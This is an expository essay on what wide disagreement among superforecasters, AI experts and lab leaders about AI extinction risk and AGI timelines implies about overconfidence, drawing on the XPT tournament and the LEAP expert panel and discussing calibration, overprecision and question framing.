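# What expert disagreement about AI risk says about individual overconfidence

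## The argument that wide disagreement reveals overconfidence

Well-informed people differ widely over how dangerous artificial intelligence is and how soon it will match human ability. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, counting a world population under 5,000 as extinction. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports a median answer of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) and 3% among 29 AI experts, about eight times as high.

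Overconfidence means having more confidence than one deserves. Researchers usually detect it by comparing what people claimed with what turned out to be true, and the reference entry *Overconfidence* makes such a benchmark part of the concept. No benchmark exists yet for extinction by 2100. The argument from disagreement tries to do without one by comparing the forecasters with each other. If their answers cannot all be right, some of them claimed to know more than they did, and an observer can conclude this without waiting until 2100.

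### Who the forecasters are

Superforecasters have a documented record of high accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Their forecasts carry authority because people have checked their probabilities against outcomes many times. But Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects like AI, to forecasts decades ahead, or to events unlike anything in the past.

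Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. Those in the XPT typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They know the technology or the arguments about it better than most superforecasters do. But a person can understand how an AI system works without knowing how often predictions like theirs come true, and people who choose to study a danger probably thought it serious to begin with.

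Lab insiders work at or lead the companies that build the most advanced models, so they see systems before the public does and know what their employers plan to train next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that something of the sort would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both statements in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Insiders' access is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but their income and standing depend on the technology mattering a great deal. A chief executive's forecast also reaches investors and regulators, which is a reason to count leaders and staff separately.

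### Calibration, overprecision, intervals and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of 50 events is well calibrated if about 40 of them happen. If only 30 happen, or 60%, the forecaster was overconfident.

Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts. If an event with an 80% forecast fails to happen, that is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster expects it one time in five. Small probabilities take even more cases to check. In a thousand comparable cases, a rate of 0.38% would produce about 4 events and a rate of 3% would produce 30, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival to 2100 would barely help. The superforecasters' median implied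 a 99.62% chance of survival and the experts' implied 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.03. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about the tournament. A claim that someone is miscalibrated about extinction therefore rests on their record on other questions or on a comparison with other people.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence, using the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who believes he got five answers right but got three has overestimated his performance. Overplacement is the mistaken belief that one is better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Suppose 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5, and 20 of them scored above 5. At most about 10 should have been wrong,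 so these students were overprecise even though they expected low scores. In forecasts of AI, overprecision shows up as ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster gives an 80% chance of containing the true value. An interval of 2028 to 2050 for the date of an event usually means a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later. Over ten such questions, about eight of the intervals should contain the answer. If only four do, the intervals were too narrow.

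The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The average score over many forecasts depends on knowledge as well as calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.21. A second forecaster, who knows which days will be wet, says 100% or 0% each morning and averages zero. Both are perfectly calibrated, even though they disagree every day.

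### Dates and one-off events

Forecasts of a date or a quantity can have medians that are far apart and still conflict very little, because each forecaster may give a wide range around the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, has a median of 2030 for AI that can match the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Ord's Forethought essay gives Kokotajlo's 80% interval as 2027 to some point after 2050. A colleague's median of 2045 for the same capability would fall within that interval.

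The conflict is plain when intervals are narrow. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking his readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about competitive programming, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible outcome would fall inside more than half of them. On a single question this could be bad luck, since calibrated people sometimes go wrong together. But Carlini reports the same pattern on every question, which luck explains poorly.

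For a yes/no event that can happen only once, such as AI causing extinction by 2100, the probability already states the forecaster's uncertainty. Someone torn evenly between arguments that imply 1% and arguments that imply 5% should say 3%, and should accept the same bets as someone who has settled firmly on 3%. The torn forecaster should usually change their estimate more in response to news. Neither estimate has an interval to widen, so the only way to correct it is to raise or lower it.

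If risks of this kind came true 3% of the time, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would be overprecise because it is too close to zero. If they came true only 0.38% of the time, the experts' median of 3% would be too far from zero, which is a form of underconfidence. The experts are overprecise only if the real risk is higher than 3%. They might still be too sure of the arguments that led them to 3%, but we can't tell that from the probability alone.

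### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Informed people give estimates that conflict.
2. Conflicting estimates cannot all be well calibrated.
3. So many of the people who gave them are overconfident.
4. Any particular forecaster, oneself included, is probably one of those people.
5. So that forecaster should widen the interval or move the probability.

Each step needs an assumption that could fail.

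**The argument assumes that the estimates answer the same question.** Forecasts of when "AGI" will arrive often do not. Ord points out that people use such terms differently and that each person's definition is usually vague. Amodei was talking about AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Their forecasts differ partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they use different thresholds. The XPT's extinction question is less open to this problem, because every participant saw the same definition. Even so, its figures may depend on how the organisers asked. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges that researchers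 do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

**The argument assumes that the forecasters share a prior.** A prior is the probability a person holds before seeing the evidence. Forecasters with a common prior would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Without one, two people can study identical evidence, reason correctly and reach 0.38% and 3%. One might start from how rarely a new technology has come close to wiping anybody out, and the other from what tends to happen to a species when a more capable one appears. There is no long record of past extinctions that would show which starting point is better. Even with a common prior, disagreement doesn't prove that anyone is miscalibrated. The two rain forecasters disagree daily and are both calibrated, because one of them knows more. Mathematical bounds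 support a weaker claim, that calibrated people with a common prior will seldom be very far apart.

**Their errors are independent.** The argument needs this premise to conclude that many forecasters are miscalibrated, not just that someone is. Suppose the forecasters' median dates for some event scatter over thirty years, while each forecaster's 80% interval is ten years wide. If their errors are independent, the scatter shows roughly how large a typical error is, and most of the intervals are too narrow.

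People who learned the same arguments from one another do not make independent errors. According to a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts, across all the subjects covered, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. If a shared background accounts for much of the experts' 3%, then the 29 experts provide much less evidence than 29 independent forecasters would, and the gap between the groups could come from a single mistake shared within one group. The members of the other group might then be well calibrated. Shared errors can also be larger than the disagreement within a group suggests, because people who make the same mistake give similar estimates.

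**The forecaster has no special reason to trust their own judgement over the others'.** Ord puts this in terms of epistemic peers, people about as well informed and as able to judge as oneself. He argues that a forecaster who holds a narrow range of dates despite peers' disagreement is treating them as very unlikely to see more clearly, when a peer would do so half the time. The reasoning fails for someone who really does have an advantage, but every group in this dispute can point to one. The superforecasters have their record, the experts their knowledge and the insiders their access. A person prone to overplacement would feel just as sure of having an advantage as someone who really had one.

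Alexander publicly worked through his own case, having put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 33%, far above the median of either XPT group. He weighed the outside view, which asks how people usually fare when they reject what the best-qualified judges say, against the inside view, his own reading of the arguments. An account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, influenced him most. McCluskey had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, and he described objections that Alexander thought weak. Alexander lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. McCluskey had seen only a small part of the tournament, so his account was weak evidence for staying at least six times above the experts. It was still relevant, because this step of the argument depends on how good the other judges were.

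The argument assumes that a person's estimate does not already allow for the disagreement. Ord's forecast for AI with transformative effects has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years away. Someone with a range that wide has presumably taken the spread of opinion into account, and widening it again for the same reason would count the disagreement twice. Groups can make the same mistake. If everyone publishes an estimate that already defers to everyone else, a reader who averages those estimates gives the common opinion too much weight. To avoid this, Alexander suggests acting on the outside view while keeping a separate record of the estimate one reaches by one's own reasoning.

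For a one-off event, the last step can also conflict with itself, because deferring to people who disagree can make someone more confident. An AI expert who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and moves halfway to the superforecasters' 0.38% arrives at 1.69%, and is now more confident than before that AI will not cause extinction.

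## How far apart the estimates of AI extinction and AGI dates are

The tournament behind the figures of 0.38% and 3% ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables show 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, so the two counts are probably swapped. The experts specialised in different dangers, including nuclear weapons and pandemics, and only about 30 specialised in AI.

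### The 2022 tournament

Over four stages, participants wrote down their own forecasts, explained them, and revised both in teams. The institute paid for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for dates after 2030 each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored better the closer they came. The institute calls this reciprocal scoring.

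Besides extinction, the participants forecast an AI catastrophe, meaning that more than 10% of humans die within five years. The medians were as follows.

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |
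| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates falls steeply as the horizon lengthens, but the gap in percentage points grows, from 0.02 points for extinction by 2030 to 2.6 points by 2100. Both groups thought extinction by 2030 was extremely unlikely, with one putting the chance at one in a million and the other at one in 5,000. Few people have any practice in telling such small probabilities apart. The ratio of 200 also depends heavily on the superforecasters' median of one in a million, a round number that people use when they mean "almost impossible". If that median had been one in 200,000, the ratio would have been 40.

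The groups differ mainly over how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2100. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts, so both seem to think that roughly one AI catastrophe in four or five would cause human extinction. This calculation is rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

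Part of the gap arises because the superforecasters were more doubtful than the AI experts that advanced AI would come soon, but a gap remains when both groups assume it arrives. After the tournament, the institute asked how likely extinction would be if AGI had arrived by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much as that would. The median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts who replied, a little over 20 people. The ratio fell from about nine to six. When the institute instead told people to assume there had been a year in which world output jumped at least 15% above any earlier year's, the medians were 1% and 3%. The follow-up question did not repeat the tournament's definition of extinction, so the before-and-after comparison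 is only approximate.

In reciprocal scoring, however, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks themselves. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the 0.38% median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%. If skill at reciprocal scoring goes with accuracy over long horizons, that is a reason to favour the low numbers. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. They did no better than the experts at predicting experts.

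The experts who finished the tournament may not represent those who began it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results cites drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and guesses that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. One result in the announcement suggests that general outlook may matter as well as knowledge of AI, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. For extinction from all causes by 2100, the median domain expert gave 6% and the median superforecaster 1%.

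The two groups' probabilities differed eightfold, but they disagreed much less about what to do. Hadshar reports that when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was in the survey after the tournament, where the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

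Neither discussion nor time has settled the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. The two groups were also about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

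### The spread inside each group

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. In the tournament's public raw data, the 88 superforecasters' highest estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 is roughly 100 billion times their lowest estimate above zero, a range of about eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This range is hard to see on an ordinary scale, where the answers look close together because half of them are 0.38% or less. A logarithmic scale makes it visible but can't include the answers of exactly zero that some participants gave. Those participants may have thought extinction impossible, or they may have rounded a tiny number down.

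One unusual answer could produce a range that wide, so the spread among the other answers matters too. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about extinction from AI, put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. At least a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters gave a lower number, even though they were forecasting all the way to 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate was therefore at least 19,000 times as high as any estimate from the lowest tenth of the group, while the median AI expert's estimate was only eight times as high as the median superforecaster's.

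The AI experts were less scattered on this question. Two of the 29 gave numbers far below the others', and the rest ranged fairly evenly, on the logarithmic scale, from about one in a thousand to near certainty, which is still a factor of several hundred. The answers for 2100 from the 15 specialists in general existential risk varied by one or two orders of magnitude. For 2030, however, the AI experts' answers covered about ten orders of magnitude, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers was more spread out than for 2100. So knowing that someone is an AI expert or a superforecaster gives only a weak clue to their estimate, and doesn't explain why one superforecaster's estimate is thousands of times higher than another's.

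The difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion would change almost no practical decision, but it matters a great deal as a claim about one's own reliability. It is hard to see what evidence about a technology nobody has built yet could justify a claim to be wrong only once in a trillion times. The most extreme low answers are therefore the best candidates for overprecision in the tournament. Some of them may reflect carelessness about zeros more than a considered belief, and the tournament's organisers found that wording alone could shift the public's answers by several orders of magnitude.

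Margins of error in the published results can be misleading, because the confidence interval around a group's median can be narrow even when the members are far apart and each of them is very unsure. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the 95% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes had an upper end only twice the lower end. Another reader replied that the interval describes the median, so it shows where the middle of the group probably lies.

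The published charts also understate the range. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* questioned the reported standard deviation of 2.6 for the superforecasters' answers on extinction by 2030. That seemed impossible if the median was one in a million and the highest answer was 10%, as the chart suggested. The organisers replied that the figure was in percentage points and that they had cut the charts off a little above the 95th percentile of all participants, which left out the highest answers. They added that a standard deviation is somewhat misleading for answers distributed so unevenly.

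People outside the tournament disagree by similar factors. Hadshar lists several of their estimates alongside the tournament's. Toby Ord gave 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, a category that includes outcomes short of extinction. The forecast on the site Metaculus was 1.9% by 2100, and an estimate under the name Fodor was 0.0005% by 2120. Ord's estimate is 20,000 times Fodor's, and the differences in dates and definitions are too small to explain that gap.

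An estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith shows how reasonable-looking differences can grow that large. He broke the risk by 2070 into steps and gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones. The first four were:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and pursue goals: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive anyway: 40%.
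- Some of them seek power with very damaging results, for instance over $1 trillion in losses: 65%.

Multiplied together, these four probabilities come to about 14%, and Carlsmith's overall estimate, after further steps, was 5%. A critic who halved each of the four would have 33%, 40%, 20% and 33%, none of which looks extreme, but their product would be 0.8%. Carlsmith and the critic could each be modestly wrong about several steps without being wildly overconfident about any one of them. But someone could only reach one in a trillion this way with a great many steps or at least one that they consider practically impossible.

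### A panel that separates doubt from disagreement

The tournament collected one probability from each person for each event, so its data show only how far apart people's estimates are. Questions about quantities can also show how unsure each person is. The institute began asking such questions regularly in June 2025, when it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys about once a month.

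*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three survey waves. The participants were 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who replied, while staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who replied. Weighting the answers to correct these imbalances barely changed the headline results, so a shared background is less of a worry here than it was among the tournament's experts.

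For a quantity, such as the share of US work hours in 2030 that generative AI will assist, each panelist gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. The researchers fit a distribution to each person's three numbers, using a beta distribution when the quantity has both a floor and a ceiling, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution when it has only one. They then take a weighted average of these distributions, called a linear pool.

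The variance of the pool splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their mean estimates

Within-forecaster variance is the average of the forecasters' own variances, and it measures how unsure individuals are. Between-forecaster variance is the variance of their means, and it measures how much they disagree. Suppose one panelist expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The within-forecaster variance is 100. Each mean lies 10 points from their average, so the between-forecaster variance is also 100. The pool's variance is the sum, 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 points. In this example, an even split between the two kinds of variance means that the panelists' central estimates are two of their own standard deviations apart.

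In the real answers on work hours, 53% of the variance was within forecasters and 47% was between them. The median expert expected 18% of hours. A quarter of experts had central estimates of 9% or less, and a quarter had 30% or more. Individuals' typical lower and upper estimates were 9% and 28%, a range of 19 points. The middle half of the pool ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, about 27 points, so the typical individual range was about 70% as wide as the pool's.

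Across all questions of this kind, individual experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation in their forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounts for 51%. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounts for only 37%. Answers on driverless taxis suggest that this is because members of the public gave much narrower ranges than experts while disagreeing with one another nearly as much. For the share of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide in 2030, the typical member of the public gave a range of 15 points, from 5% to 20%, and the middle half of the public's central estimates spanned 24 points. The experts' typical range was 27 points, and the middle half of their central estimates spanned 30 points.

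These percentages are less exact than they look. Panelists never describe what lies below their lower number or above their upper one, so the tails come from the fitted curve. Variance is very sensitive to the tails, and the researchers warn that their results may be less reliable there. A 49% share also doesn't show that experts are overprecise, because some of the disagreement could come from people knowing different things.

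### Company staff and company leaders

Murphy and colleagues found hardly any sign that the disagreement follows professional lines, with economists sceptical and people in the industry excited. They compared every pair of the four expert groups on each of 68 forecasts about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and luck alone would produce about 20 if the groups did not differ at all. The excess of 12 is weak evidence of a real difference, because answers to related questions tend to move together.

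Superforecasters and experts differed more often, but they were still statistically indistinguishable on 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on most of the rest. Some gaps were large. The median expert forecast that driverless taxis would make 20% of trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster forecast 8%. Superforecasters expected more from AI in drug discovery, forecasting that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45% of new drug sales in 2040, against the experts' 25%.

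The industry result is only limited evidence about the staff of frontier labs. Of the 76 industry panelists, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and comparisons between such small groups easily miss moderate differences. Still, the companies' leaders give very early dates, so if people in the industry generally shared their expectations, some sign of it should have appeared.

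Murphy and colleagues collected several of these statements. In January 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI might exceed the intelligence of all humans by 2027 or 2028, and put the chance of this by 2030 at about 100%. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that something one could reasonably call AGI would come "maybe in the next five to 10 years" (2030 to 2035), possibly at the lower end.

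The researchers sum up the leaders' predictions as 2026 to 2029, which leaves out Hassabis's entire range. The leaders disagree by several years even though their companies have similar information about the technology. Most gave no interval. Musk's figure of about 100% is the clearest case among these statements of a probability too close to 1, because it leaves almost no room for error.

To compare the panel with the leaders, Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for 2030 and asked panelists how likely the panel was to eventually choose each one as the best match. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert gave this a 23% chance, and the middle half of experts gave it between 10% and 30%. The average expert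 gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. None of the leaders was answering this question, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot compare the two directly. But a person who shared Altman's or Musk's expectations would surely put the rapid scenario well above 30%.

The leaders also made their statements in interviews, posts and letters, where nobody pays them for accuracy. The institute will score the panelists' forecasts and awards prizes for the best. That difference in incentives could explain some of the gap, though it cannot show which side is right.

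### Dates for AGI

In Wave 8 of the panel, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this, assuming it happens.

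In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts an even chance of AGI in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians for the separate questions may come from different people.

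The middle half of the typical expert's distribution spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065, and an 80% interval would be considerably longer. Kokotajlo's median of 2030, for a capability at least as demanding, lies well outside even that longer interval, but the panel's estimate of 2050 falls inside his own interval.

The superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters had been the more sceptical group, giving only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks they can complete. In the newer forecasts, the median superforecaster expected systems to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037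 for the public.

Answers to a repeated question show the same pattern. The institute asked panelists in 2025 and again in Wave 8 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months because the superforecasters' mean rose more.

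Surveys of AI researchers are older than either project and usually sample people who publish at the leading machine learning conferences. Murphy and colleagues point out that the researchers who replied to the 2018 survey by Grace and colleagues had less experience and fewer citations than those who did not, and that people with those traits were more optimistic about when AI would reach human level. The median date from such a survey therefore depends partly on who replies. In the 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI reached human level. The tournament's AI experts gave a similar figure, 6%, for extinction by 2100 if AGI came by 2070.

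### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel again forecast the chance of a catastrophe, still defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians for two of the scenarios. If progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

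These numbers are close to the ones from 2022. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 2.13%, almost the same as the panel's median under slow progress, and the AI experts' was 12%, near the panel's median under rapid progress. A typical expert in 2026 would move most of the way from one group's answer to the other's after learning how fast AI had advanced by 2030. The panel is a broader group than the tournament's AI experts and answered four years later, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it fits the evidence from the tournament's follow-up survey that expectations about timing account for some of the gap.

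The panel's estimate without any assumption about progress probably lies between the two. If the average expert still gives slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, and the risk in the remaining 49% of cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This is a rough guide at best, because it mixes averages with medians and answers from different survey waves.

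Experts and superforecasters are much closer on smaller disasters. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. A superforecaster can give a low estimate of extinction and still strongly expect AI to cause serious harm, because they doubt that this harm would lead to the death of a large part of humanity.

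Wave 10 ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026 and covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid. The same panel had just given a 10% chance of a catastrophe in that scenario. The two forecasts are compatible because a median is the middle outcome, which a 10% chance of disaster barely changes.

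In the table below, some spreads show how far apart different people's estimates are, and others show one typical person's own range. A dash means the institute's summaries give a median without a spread.

| Group | Date of forecast | Question | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Between people: about 11 orders of magnitude, leaving out zeros |
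| AI experts (29) | 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | Between people: about 0.1% to near certainty, with two much lower answers |
| AI experts (29) | 2022 | AI extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | Between people: about 10 orders of magnitude |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | Chance of the "rapid" scenario by 2030 | 20% (average 23%) | Between people: middle half 10% to 30% |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | One typical expert: middle half 2039 to 2065 |
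| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | – |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, slow progress | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, rapid progress | 10% | – |
| Lab leaders (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk) | December 2024 to August 2025 | Date of AI at or above human level, each in their own terms | No median | Between people: 2026 to 2035 |

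## How much of the spread comes from the way questions are asked

Two people who hold the same view of AI can give very different estimates because one of them rounds or has a different event in mind. This kind of spread is measurement error. It shows that people report their views inaccurately, which is a less serious fault than overconfidence.

### The same people, asked in percentages and in odds

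Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Karger said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that both figures fall between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

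The institute then asked the same people again, using a form that listed about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than the first answer, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

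The respondents can't have learned anything about AI in between that would justify such a change, so at least one set of answers doesn't accurately reflect what they believed. The experiment doesn't show which one, or why, because it changed both the format and the list of rare events. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed testing these changes separately, by showing some people the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others only the odds of common events (1 in 6 for a die landing on 5).

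When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger thought they might be badly miscalibrated, or might just be using the bottom of the list to say that the risk is very low. If they were doing the latter, they never meant 1 in 30 million as a literal estimate, and they may not have meant 2% as one either. Karger also cited Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told interviewers that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

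In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not tested experts or superforecasters this way. One of its employees, speaking for himself, guessed that the effect would be smaller for them, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large, because the public's answers moved by almost six orders of magnitude. He imagined a drop of three orders of magnitude for superforecasters and four for experts. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, which would nearly close the gap and leave the experts slightly lower. There is no evidence that this would happen, but there is little evidence against it until someone runs the test.

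### Why small probabilities go wrong

Many people answer in whole percentages. Someone who thinks a risk is one in a thousand must choose between 0 and 1%, and so either denies the risk or overstates it tenfold. Rethink Priorities (2024) looked back at its earlier US survey on extinction from AI by 2100 and found that the most common answer was about 1%. Some people presumably believed 1%, and others wanted the smallest number that isn't zero. Superforecasters also round, but more often down. On each of four extinction questions in the tournament, between five and eight of them answered exactly zero.

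Forms that require answers to add up to 100% tend to push small probabilities up. Suppose a respondent has to divide 100 points between "no disaster" and five kinds of disaster, and believes that each kind has a chance of one in a thousand. If they give each disaster one point, because zero seems wrong, they report a total risk of 5% when they believe 0.5%. The same person would have reported 1% on a form that listed a single disaster.

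On ordinary questions, practice corrects habits like these, because forecasters find out how often they were right. But learning to tell 60% from 70% on a public forecasting site doesn't train a forecaster to tell 0.004% from 0.008%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes judging existential risk as a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. People can handle tiny probabilities well when they can calculate them, as with a lottery, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI risk.

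Researchers can still find out which way of asking works best by asking about rare events whose frequency they roughly know, such as Karger's examples of deaths from lightning and falling fridges. Karger described one such study, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats were producing more accurate answers than others. It had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

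### Different events under one name

A "probability of doom" can refer to extinction, to the tournament's catastrophe (more than 10% of people dead within five years) or to the existential catastrophe whose probability Ord estimated, which also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose most of what humanity could have achieved. The last two overlap, but neither includes all of the other. A disaster that killed a fifth of the world's population within five years would be a catastrophe in the tournament's sense, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered.

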